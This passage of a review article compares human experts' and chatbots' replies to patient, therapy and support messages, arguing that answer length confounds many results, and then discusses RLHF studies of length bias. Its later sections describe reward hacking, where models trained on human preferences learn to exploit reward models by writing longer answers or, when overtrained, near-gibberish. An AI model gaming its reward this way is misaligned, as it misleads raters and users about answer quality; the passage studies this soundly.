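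The result may not apply to other centres or models. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of medication queries in which raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the doctors' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The raters weren't blinded either, and Krichevsky and colleagues don't consider them independent.

### A tie against a published book

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a Chinese question-and-answer book for people with inflammatory bowel disease. Eight specialists did most of the work on the book, 55 other practitioners contributed, and it had gone through nine printings. Three specialists and three patients compared the two sets of answers to 263 questions and preferred ChatGPT's in 48.4% of 1,578 choices (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 50.9%).

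The raters scored ChatGPT's answers higher for completeness, the most obvious benefit of a longer answer, giving them 4.21 out of 5 and the book's answers 3.88. But they rated the two almost the same for accuracy and for overall quality, where ChatGPT scored 3.98 and the book 3.95.

Yan and colleagues give no word counts, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT's answers were longer. They mention a "more words, more reason" effect because answers that scored well for completeness tended to score well on other measures too. But these scores are all opinions of the same answer, and a rater who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, regardless of its length.

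Patients had helped write the book's answers to 20 of the questions, mostly on psychological problems, and these answers did significantly better than ChatGPT's. This is a small part of the sample, but it suggests that knowing what patients worry about can matter more than general coverage. The researchers also helped ChatGPT with up to three extra prompts when it misunderstood a question.

### Questions about autism

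*Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 239 questions from consultations about autism on DXY, a Chinese medical website where patients pay for advice. GPT-4 and Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, answered the same questions. Three senior physicians, all co-authors, chose the best of the three answers each time. They chose the DXY doctor's answer in 46.9% of cases, GPT-4's in 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's in 18.3%.

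He and colleagues present this as a win for the doctors, but it was a three-way vote, and the two chatbots may have split the votes for AI. The paper doesn't report which answer came second when ERNIE Bot came first. The doctors would have won 47% of direct comparisons with ChatGPT if ChatGPT's answer always came second in those cases, and 65% if the doctor's always did. So the doctors probably had an advantage over ChatGPT, but it may have been small.

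In a study by He and colleagues, ChatGPT scored higher than the doctors for empathy (3.64 against 3.13) and about the same for correctness, but lower for usefulness (3.40 against 3.54). Some of the patients wanted the name of a specialist or a good Chinese book on autism, and a chatbot's general advice doesn't help much with that. The researchers also suggest that doctors may try harder when patients are paying. They report no answer lengths.

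### Messages from cancer patients

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, had GPT-4 respond to 4,257 message records from the patients of 17 Chinese oncologists. They sorted the records into patient education, such as explaining a symptom or a scan, and medical decision-making, such as choosing a treatment. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the replies from GPT-4 and the oncologists. The raters didn't choose a winner, so there is no win rate, but the empathy ratings depended a lot on the task and on who was rating.

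| Task | Raters | Oncologists' replies rated great or excellent for empathy | GPT-4's replies rated great or excellent for empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Patient education | Patients | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| Decision-making | Oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Decision-making | Patients | 70.3% | 16.9% |

The oncologists found GPT-4 more empathetic than their colleagues in both tasks. The patients slightly preferred the doctors on education and overwhelmingly preferred them on decisions. On decisions, the patients found 93.3% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. Yet the oncologists rated 98.0% of the doctors' replies and 96.9% of GPT-4's as fully accurate.

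Bai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to length. They suggest that GPT-4's long replies gave a "false sense of empathy" and made it hard for patients to find the important part. This is plausible but remains a guess, because they report no word counts. If they are right, length raised one group's ratings and lowered the other's.

Another explanation is that GPT-4 saw only the patient's message, while in many cases the doctor already knew the patient's history. Bai and colleagues describe patients who report nausea without mentioning their cancer treatment. A doctor who knows about the treatment considers whether chemotherapy is the cause, while GPT-4 may just suggest a change of diet. Cancer patients could find that reply cold whether it was long or short.

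### Two more wins for AI

In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), four urologists and two chatbots running on GPT-4 answered 20 common questions about an enlarged prostate. Five men aged 56 to 82 without medical training ranked the six answers to each question from best to worst. The chatbots' average rank was 2.6 and the urologists' was 3.9. These averages imply that a chatbot's answer beat a urologist's about 70% of the time.

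Two specialists rated the chatbots' answers about as accurate as the urologists' (4.5 and 4.6 out of 6) but more complete. They rated 55% of the chatbots' answers comprehensive, compared with 5% of the urologists', and 53% of the urologists' answers incomplete. Unlike the urologists, who only answered the question, the chatbots also explained abbreviations and gave background.

The median ChatGPT answer had 300 words. Robinson and colleagues give no figure for the urologists but describe the chatbots' answers as longer. They found that answers with more words got better ratings but did not examine how far word count itself was responsible. They were better placed than most to do so, because each question had six answers, four of them by different urologists. They could have checked whether the chatbots still won against the longest of the four urologists' answers, although that would have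 been subsetting, with all its problems.

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, by Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (January 2026), again used questions from Reddit. For each of three questions, 52 physicians, about half of them in North America and a quarter in Africa, ranked unlabelled answers from a verified doctor, GPT-4 and Meta AI. GPT-4 beat the doctor in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost the same as ChatGPT's win rate in the original Reddit study. The average ranks imply that Meta AI beat the doctor about 74% of the time.

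Brooks and colleagues drew the doctors' answers from recent ones that Reddit users had rated highly, so they weren't a poor selection. But the paper neither reports nor controls for length, so it repeats the original result without the most useful check on it. Brooks and colleagues think the chatbots may have benefited from better organization and formatting, but they didn't test that explanation either. The comparison between regions means little because only one of the physicians was in Europe.

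### Does the length gap predict the result?

| Study | Model | Raters | Length (doctors / AI) | How the researchers handled length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Stanford version of GPT-4 | 30 members of the public | 254 / 1,471 characters (mean) | Separate regressions for clinicians and AI | AI won: satisfaction 3.96 against 3.05 |
| Robinson and colleagues | GPT-4, two versions | 5 laymen; 2 urologists for accuracy and completeness | Not given / 300 words (median) | Noted a correlation with ratings | AI won: average rank 2.6 against 3.9 |
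| Brooks and colleagues | GPT-4 and Meta AI | 52 physicians | Not reported | None | AI won: GPT-4 preferred in 79% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 3 specialists, 3 patients | Not reported | None | Tie: AI preferred in 48.4% |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3 oncologists, 20 patients | Not reported | None | Mixed: depended on task and raters |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot | 3 senior physicians | Not reported | None | Doctors 46.9%, ChatGPT 34.9%, ERNIE Bot 18.3% |
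| Krichevsky and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 3 physicians | 77 / 186 words (median) | Compared word counts only | Doctors won: preferred in 97% to 100% |

Including the original Reddit study, three medical comparisons have answer lengths for both AI and doctors. The AI lost when its answers were 2.4 times as long as the doctors', and won when they were 4 and 5.8 times as long. At first sight, AI does better the longer its answers are relative to the doctors'.

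In Hannover, the AI's answers were usually longer than the experts', but it won just 3 of 210 comparisons. If raters simply favoured longer answers, it should have had some advantage there too. Either the raters disliked the extra words, or the errors mattered so much more that any preference for length had no visible effect. Three studies with different questions, models and raters can't establish a trend, and the word counts missing from the other papers might reverse the pattern seen in these three.

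Factual errors explain the Hannover result well but not the others. AI won the urology study, tied the bowel disease study and probably lost the autism study, yet experts rated it about as accurate as the doctors in all three.

The raters' expertise doesn't explain much either. Members of the public preferred AI in two of the studies, but so did the physicians who judged Reddit answers. The cancer patients judged GPT-4 much more harshly than the oncologists did. In the bowel disease study, specialists thought the doctors' answers were more accurate and patients thought ChatGPT's were, but neither group rated one significantly higher in overall quality.

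The amount of work the doctors put in fits the results better. AI beat volunteers on Reddit and clinicians answering routine messages. It tied with a book that dozens of practitioners had worked on, and did worse against doctors whose patients were paying. It lost almost every comparison in the Hannover study, where Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the experts typically took 30 to 120 minutes per answer. The urology study is a possible exception, because the researchers asked the urologists for the "best answer possible". But the request may have had little effect, since specialists judged more than half of the urologists' answers incomplete.

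The Hannover doctors spent up to two hours but typically wrote 77 words, not many more than the Reddit volunteers. If raters had been reacting mainly to brevity, the Hannover doctors should have done badly too. This suggests that the volunteers' answers lost partly because the volunteers had spent little time on them, and that extra thought would have improved them more than extra length. But the Hannover raters were doctors judging advice for other doctors, who may want a short answer more than a worried patient does.

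The studies also used different models. GPT-3.5 had both the tie and the worst loss, and newer models probably make fewer of the kind of errors that ruined its answers in Hannover. Even the 2026 study used GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### The 2026 review of empathy

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies published up to March 2025, none of them a randomized trial. In a pooled analysis of four that measured empathy, AI answers scored an estimated 1.02 standard deviations higher than doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60), a large difference by the usual conventions.

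The studies behind the average differ widely. In one from Germany, patients rated GPT-4's empathy at an average of 4.18 out of 5 and doctors' at 2.70. In another, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT only 1.38 points above neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, and were about equally satisfied with both. Richter and colleagues also mistakenly reported the bowel disease study's scores for overall quality (3.98 and 3.95) as scores for empathy. The empathy scores averaged 4.06 and 3.99. Both gaps are tiny, so the mistake probably has little effect on the pooled estimate.

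A more important limitation is that the pooled estimate isn't adjusted for answer length, and adding more studies of this kind wouldn't show how much of AI's lead comes from length. Richter and colleagues call longer answers "double-edged" because they can contain more information but be less concise. In the autism study, which is also one of the four, ChatGPT won on empathy but raters chose the doctors' answers more often, so even a real lead in empathy doesn't necessarily make raters prefer an answer.

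### What long drafts cost clinicians and patients

The urologists may have written less because typing long replies is slow. Robinson and colleagues calculate that ChatGPT's median answer of 300 words would take seven or eight minutes to type at an average speed. To save clinicians this typing, hospitals have begun to have AI draft replies, though clinicians still have to read and check the drafts before sending them.

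*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a trial of such drafts at UC San Diego Health with 122 physicians, some of whom served as a comparison group. Access to the drafts was associated with more time spent reading and significantly longer replies, but no change in the time spent replying.

Some of those extra words were probably courtesies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, which covers the San Diego study, reports that physicians found the drafts useful for adding empathy but sometimes too nice or too likely to suggest a visit. In the published examples, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote much of the substance. If this was typical, the length of the final message is a poor guide to how much useful information the AI added.

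*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a similar result from a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians used the AI draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept a substantial part of it, but they took longer to read before acting, and the total time stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that clinicians may use the drafts for their phrasing and tone, or because starting from a draft takes less mental effort.

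*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time. In real hospital trials, clinicians made limited use of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

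The main drawback of wordier answers for patients is that they can be harder to read. Healio's *Empathic AI responses to patient inquires could be the answer* (2024) reports a blinded study in which 16 primary care physicians rated 175 GPT-4 drafts and 169 replies from health care staff. The physicians rated the drafts higher for communication style, which covered tone, clarity and wordiness (3.70 against 3.38), and about the same for content. But William Small, who led the study, warned that the AI used wordier and more complex language at a higher reading level. The researchers didn't ask any patients, and the physicians' ratings may not reflect the difficulty some patients have with such language, because physicians can read it easily.

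AI answers aren't always harder to read. In the bowel disease study, ChatGPT's answers and the book's both had a median reading level of seventh grade, although a quarter of the book's answers were at fourth grade or below. Richter and colleagues also describe a Chinese study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10. The study compared these rewrites with the standard reports, not with a short explanation from a doctor. A similar comprehension test on doctors' and chatbots' replies to the same messages would show whether patients learn more from the longer reply or just like it better.

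## Therapists, crisis-line workers and AI replies

Sounding caring is a larger part of the job for therapists and crisis-line volunteers than for doctors who answer questions on Reddit, so therapists and volunteers should be harder for a chatbot to beat. In two studies from 2025, participants still rated the chatbot's replies higher. One of these studies measured length but didn't adjust the ratings for it, and the other doesn't report length. A third study equalized length, but it compared two AI models with each other.

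### Therapists who knew they were competing

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, compared replies to 18 vignettes (short scenes) from couple therapy. In the example they gave ChatGPT, a depressed partner says being told to "snap out of it" makes them feel misunderstood.

Thirteen therapists took part, most of them clinical psychologists, with between 5 and more than 20 years of experience. Each had a month to write nine replies, knowing that the researchers would compare them with ChatGPT's. The therapists were split into two groups that voted on each other's replies. For each vignette, the researchers compared ChatGPT's reply only with the therapist reply that got the most votes, out of six or seven.

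ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, also wrote several replies to each vignette, and the research team picked the best. Its prompt defined five "common factors", qualities that all successful therapies are supposed to share, such as empathy and a good working relationship with the client. Neither side had a length limit.

The researchers then showed 830 American adults one reply to each vignette, chosen at random from the therapist's and ChatGPT's. Participants answered five questions about each reply, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, on seven-point scales that gave a total score from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' 26.12. Participants were poor at guessing the author, with 56.1% of guesses correct for the therapists' replies and 51.2% for ChatGPT's.

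Hatch and colleagues call this difference large and put it at 1.63 standard deviations, but it is only a third of a point per question. A difference of 1.6 points would equal 1.63 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about one point, on a scale with a range of 30. The paper's own breakdown of the ratings has standard deviations of about 3 points, which would make the lead roughly half a standard deviation, an ordinary result for this field. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects in which AI-written text led on empathy by 0.54 standard deviations.

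Hatch's therapists knew they were in a contest and had plenty of time, but they still wrote about half as much as ChatGPT. Haste therefore can't be the whole reason that experts write less, and the study also removes the objection that the experts weren't trying. Howe and colleagues had already pointed out that advice columnists, unlike the doctors in earlier studies, were trying to show empathy, but those columnists didn't know about any contest.

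The conditions still weren't quite equal. ChatGPT's prompt explained in detail the qualities that participants would rate. The therapists knew that the comparison would cover the common factors, but the paper doesn't mention whether they received the same explanation. Four of the thirteen therapists also had no background in couple therapy.

### Which differences survived adjustment for length

The article gives no word counts, only a ratio. ChatGPT's replies were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'. Hatch and colleagues also counted parts of speech:

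| | ChatGPT's count relative to therapists' | After adjusting for length (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 2.56 | 1.31 (1.10–1.57) |
| Adjectives | 2.78 | 1.40 (1.05–1.88) |
| Verbs | 2.56 | 0.94 (0.77–1.15) |
| Adverbs | 1.64 | 1.13 (0.83–1.51) |
| Pronouns | 1.64 | 1.04 (0.86–1.25) |

The unadjusted figure for verbs is probably a misprint, since both it and its interval are identical to those for nouns.

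After the adjustment, ChatGPT still used about 31% more nouns and 40% more adjectives, but verbs, adverbs and pronouns showed no reliable difference. Hatch and colleagues suggest that nouns and adjectives supply context, which may explain ChatGPT's higher ratings. That is possible, but a reply full of stock phrases like "open communication" and "emotional safety" would also have plenty of nouns and adjectives. The researchers didn't report whether participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of them.

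Nor did they adjust the participants' ratings for length. They adjusted a different set of scores, from a language model that estimated how likely each of the 36 replies was to be, for example, "empathic" rather than "apathetic". This table gives ChatGPT's lead on those scores in standard deviations:

| Quality | Before adjustment | After adjusting for length and parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | 1.00 (0.40 to 1.59) | 0.83 (−0.02 to 1.69) |
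| Empathic | 0.75 (0.11 to 1.40) | 0.25 (−0.73 to 1.18) |
| Culturally competent | 0.81 (0.17 to 1.46) | 0.97 (0.01 to 1.92) |

After adjustment for length and five parts of speech together, only ChatGPT's lead in cultural competence is still reliably above zero, and only barely. Its lead in empathy falls by two thirds from 0.75, but the adjusted interval is so wide that the true lead could be larger than 0.75. The drop therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT seemed empathic mainly because it wrote more. Longer replies also contain more of every part of speech, so 36 replies are far too few to separate the effect of length from the effects of the parts of speech.

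The paper's abstract suggests that parts of speech and sentiment may explain ChatGPT's higher ratings. ChatGPT's replies had more positive sentiment (by 0.92 standard deviations) and less negative sentiment (by 1.04), but the researchers left sentiment out of the adjustment, so they haven't shown that tone affected the ratings. The replies and ratings are public, so anyone could rerun the main comparison with word count included, but the result would be imprecise because each vignette has only one reply from each side.

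### Crisis-line volunteers

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read about someone's good or bad experience, then read one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply.

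| Experiment | Who wrote the human replies | Did participants know which reply was AI? | Compassion (AI / human) | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online participants selected for their empathy | No | 4.08 / 3.50 | More than half, share not given |
| 2 | The same selected group | Half of them | 4.06 / 3.60 | 68% if hidden, 57% if labelled |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Half of them | 4.08 / 3.47 | 74% if hidden, 62% if labelled |
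| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 / 3.41 | More than half, share not given |

GPT-4's answers were labelled in experiment 4, so the comparison was not blinded, but GPT-4 still led. The only blinded test against crisis-line volunteers was half of experiment 3, where GPT-4 led by 0.83 points.

The experts were five volunteers from a Toronto helpline, trained to support callers by telephone. They may not have been especially good at the different task of writing a single reply to an imaginary stranger. In a supplementary comparison, participants rated the volunteers' replies as no more compassionate than those written by the selected online participants.

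The article doesn't report the length of any reply, and it doesn't describe limiting, matching or adjusting for length. Ovsyannikova and colleagues were aware of the issue, since they mention that ChatGPT wrote much more than the doctors on Reddit. In the first two experiments, they chose the human writers partly for their "level of detail", which probably favoured people who wrote more. They used the replies of all five crisis-line volunteers without selecting for detail.

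GPT-4's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 points against 0.32 in experiment 1, and 0.71 against 0.51 in experiment 3), which suggests that raters weren't just choosing the longer text. A preference for longer replies alone would produce the same lead for both, unless GPT-4 also wrote more, relative to the human writers, when the experience was bad. That can't be ruled out without word counts.

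### What changed when two models wrote equally long replies

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, had human experts judge replies instead of writing them. The researchers trained a small model, PsyCo-Llama3-8B, to write counselling replies that score well on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and safety. Two hired psychotherapists then compared its replies with GPT-4o's, judging 100 pairs with no length limit and 100 in which the small model's replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's.

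The therapists preferred PsyCo-Llama3-8B overall, both with and without the length limit, and on nearly every principle. The exception was clarity, where it did worse than GPT-4o without the limit, mainly because it wrote more. With the limit, it did better on clarity, safety, and suiting the reply to how ready the client is to change. It also kept its lead in empathy, so such a lead can persist when replies are equally long, at least between two AI models.

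The result for clarity is partly true by definition, because the principle includes brevity and longer replies lose marks for their length. The definition of safety doesn't include length, but a longer reply may contain more that could upset someone. One detail that doesn't fit is that when the therapists scored PsyCo-Llama3-8B's replies on their own, clarity under the length limit was the only score that did not average above 4 out of 5.

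An example in the paper shows how length can hurt clarity. A client is afraid of making wrong decisions and wants to learn to trust themselves. GPT-4o answers in about 260 words and PsyCo-Llama3-8B in about 410. The longer reply praises the client's courage, introduces a timed breathing and reflection exercise, and asks nine questions, while GPT-4o asks four. Each question might be useful in a session, but few people could answer all nine at once.

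Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge a much larger set of replies, including its own. It agreed with the therapists in 82.5% of cases. These are the win rates against GPT-4o:

| Model | No length limit | With length limit |
|---|---|---|
| PsyCo-Llama3-8B | 87.0% | 77.0% |
| Same base model, simpler training | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Same base model, no counselling training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Smaller model, full training | 69.4% | 46.4% |
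| Smaller model, simpler training | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| Smaller model, no counselling training | 28.5% | 15.0% |

PsyCo-Llama3-8B lost 10 of its 37 points above chance. The other three trained models lost 22 to 24 points each, which eliminated their lead over GPT-4o.

The two untrained models also lost 11 and 14 points, although they were already losing most comparisons. Perhaps they too had been writing more than GPT-4o. But small models may also write worse when they have to keep to a set length, in which case some or all of PsyCo-Llama3-8B's 10-point drop could come from the instruction rather than the shorter answers.

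### Whether length is part of caring

Some of the things that make a reply feel caring also make it longer. In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked participants how responsive each reply was, meaning how far it showed understanding, validation and care. The questions covered restating what the person had said, asking for more, affirming their feelings and offering comfort. GPT-4 scored higher than the crisis-line volunteers on understanding (3.23 against 2.99), validation (3.54 against 3.24) and care (3.24 against 2.69), and these scores explained part of its lead in compassion.

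Two sentences leave little room, so cutting GPT-4's replies to that length would probably remove some of the restating and comforting along with the padding. Still, length is only a means to these things. *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* describes good support messages as ones that acknowledge a person's feelings and help them see the situation differently, and treats length as a separate feature.

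Length can also make a reply seem caring because it suggests effort. A friend who writes three paragraphs has spent time on them, and raters who don't know who wrote a reply may credit a chatbot with the same effort. Removing this part of the chatbot's advantage would make the comparison fairer.

The labels in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much of GPT-4's lead could come from mistaken credit for effort, because people who know that AI wrote a reply have little reason to give that credit. With labels, the lead fell from 0.65 to 0.27 points in experiment 2 and from 0.83 to 0.38 in experiment 3. Mistaken credit could therefore account for a bit over half of the lead at most, unless raters give it out of habit even when they know AI wrote the reply. It could also account for none of the lead, which may have shrunk only because some people dislike advice from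 AI.

Other evidence suggests that beliefs about the author matter a lot. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, replies labelled as human seemed more empathic than replies labelled as AI across different reply lengths. Hatch's participants gave an average of 29.46 to replies they thought a therapist had written and 23.78 to those they attributed to ChatGPT. This gap is more than three times ChatGPT's actual lead. But participants formed these beliefs themselves, and they may have guessed "therapist" because they liked the reply.

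Therapists themselves don't seem to regard length as caring. In Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, 17 licensed therapists typed replies to two scripted clients, as if they were texting. They averaged 392.5 words in total, compared with 1,414.9 for chatbots given the same messages. Two researchers coded what the replies did:

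| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Named the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much but named the client's emotions no more often, and the difference in sympathy was not statistically significant. Many of the extra words seem to have been advice, which the therapists considered premature without asking more questions first.

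The therapists also read some of the chatbots' conversations, knowing that they came from AI. They found shorter replies more humanlike, and one therapist called them easier to digest. In one script the client became suicidal, and a therapist said that a person under that much stress is "not gonna be reading all of this text". The therapist thought the emergency number should come first. But the therapists ranked ChatGPT first for that script, ahead of Pi, a chatbot whose shorter replies they had liked in the other script.

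People without clinical training may judge length differently. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* compared one AI reply to a health question with one much shorter human reply. The AI reply's biggest advantage was in how appropriate its length was judged to be.

The format of these studies probably favours long replies too. A therapist who asks a good question expects an answer and can offer comfort or advice afterwards. Raters who see only one reply never see that exchange, while a chatbot that puts sympathy, questions and suggestions into a single message gets credit for all of them. Hatch's vignettes and Zhang's counselling replies both have this problem. Scholich's scripts had five or six messages each, but the client's next message stayed the same whatever the therapist had asked. Limiting both sides to the same number of words per reply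 wouldn't solve this. A fairer test would set an equal word limit for the whole conversation and let each side decide how to divide it between replies.

Hatch's and Ovsyannikova's participants also rated replies to someone else's troubles. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which tested support for people facing verbal harassment, participants reported feeling more heard after AI replies than after experts' replies (5.43 against 4.15) and better able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). Such reports may still miss what helps, because people can underrate support that does them good, as *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* warns. It cites a study of public speaking in which talking about feelings was associated with less fear but not with higher ratings of support.

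## Summaries written by people and by models trained on human preferences

Few of the medical and therapy studies estimated which answer raters would prefer if both were equally long. OpenAI researchers had already made this estimate for summaries in 2020, and their model kept about three quarters of its advantage over summaries written by people. Training on human preferences, as they did, also helps explain why chatbots write so much.

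### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and limited the models' summaries to 48 tokens, about 36 English words. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.

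Raters preferred summaries by the largest model trained on human preferences to the posters' own about 70% of the time. The model's summaries were also longer, towards the upper end of the permitted range. The paper gives no average lengths, but under its limits a model's summary could be at most twice as long as the poster's. By comparison, ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the doctors in the Reddit medical study.

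To adjust for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choices from who wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. With the lengths set equal, the predicted preference for the model's summaries was about 65%. The model's advantage above chance fell from 20 percentage points to 15, so length accounted for about a quarter of it. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post about the study, the researchers describe this share as "a minority of our gains".

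This adjustment is more trustworthy than a similar one would be for most of the medical studies, because the length limits made the two sides' lengths overlap. However, it covers only small differences in length. Suppose the model's summaries were typically a third longer than the posters', and the effect of length kept growing at the same rate as the ratio increased. A text four times as long as its rival would then win about 75% of the time on length alone, close to ChatGPT's 78.6% against the Reddit doctors. If the model's summaries were twice as long, the most that the limits allow, the same calculation gives only 61%. Neither figure is a serious estimate for medical answers, since going from 27 words to 36 is very different from going from 52 to 211. But a modest effect of length in the summary study does not rule out a large one in the medical study.

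The result is weak evidence about experts, because the posters were ordinary Reddit users adding a line or two to their own posts. A reviewer of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), described such reference summaries as "usually noisy". OpenAI also concedes that the reference summaries are not of the highest possible quality and that its models had probably not reached human-level performance. Raters gave the model's summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time.

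### How training on preferences makes answers longer

Stiennon and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now routinely use for chatbots. It starts with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. The researchers use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores are the rewards. In the usual version, the rewards of answers A and B predict how often raters will prefer A:

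P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted win rate of 50%, and an answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a predicted win rate of 73%. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

If raters choose longer answers slightly more often, the reward model can learn to reward length, and training will then make the language model write more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls this the most common way for models to exploit their rewards, and notes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. OpenAI says, for example, that raters in the summary study tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed.

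The reward model can also have a stronger taste for length than the people it imitates. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix has slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%.)

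Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. OpenAI's post illustrates what can happen when training goes too far, using a question on Reddit from a 28-year-old who wondered whether he was too old to start gymnastics. His own summary had 20 words. After a moderate amount of training, the model wrote a 25-word summary that included asking whether it was too late "given I live in San Jose CA". After far too much training, it wrote 34 words of near-gibberish about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby.

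### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured each of these steps on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers, Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
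| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT raters had only a slight preference for longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the language model wrote more than twice as much after training. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned very little from most of the training pairs. The reward models' confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, including when those predictions were wrong. Length seems to be easier for a reward model to learn when the content is difficult to judge.

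For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training improves the content, rewards should rise among answers of similar length. Training that only makes answers longer will move more of them into the high-scoring groups without changing the average reward within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups.

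The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept answers shorter, length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. The share of the gain not due to length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so they could not get much longer.

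These shares are much larger than the quarter in the summary study, but the two studies measured different things. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of people's preference for the model over the posters was associated with length, while Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the increase in the reward model's scores was. A reward model that overrates length will produce a large share even if people care about length only slightly.

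### Training a model on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also tried training with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. The researchers used language models as simulated raters to compare the models trained with this reward to the starting model. As a further check, they had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest.

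| Win rate against the starting model (average length) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal RLHF | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF on length alone | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length alone, no penalty for moving away | 53% (167 tokens) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on a reward model, even though reward models are meant to learn what people find helpful. On WebGPT, normal RLHF scored only two points higher than training on length alone, and its answers were almost twice as long.

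But length alone didn't determine which answers the simulated raters preferred. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers won about as often as expected by chance, even though it was longer than the answers from the model trained on length. Removing the penalty made that model's answers even longer but lowered their win rate on both. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from filling space with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive answers.

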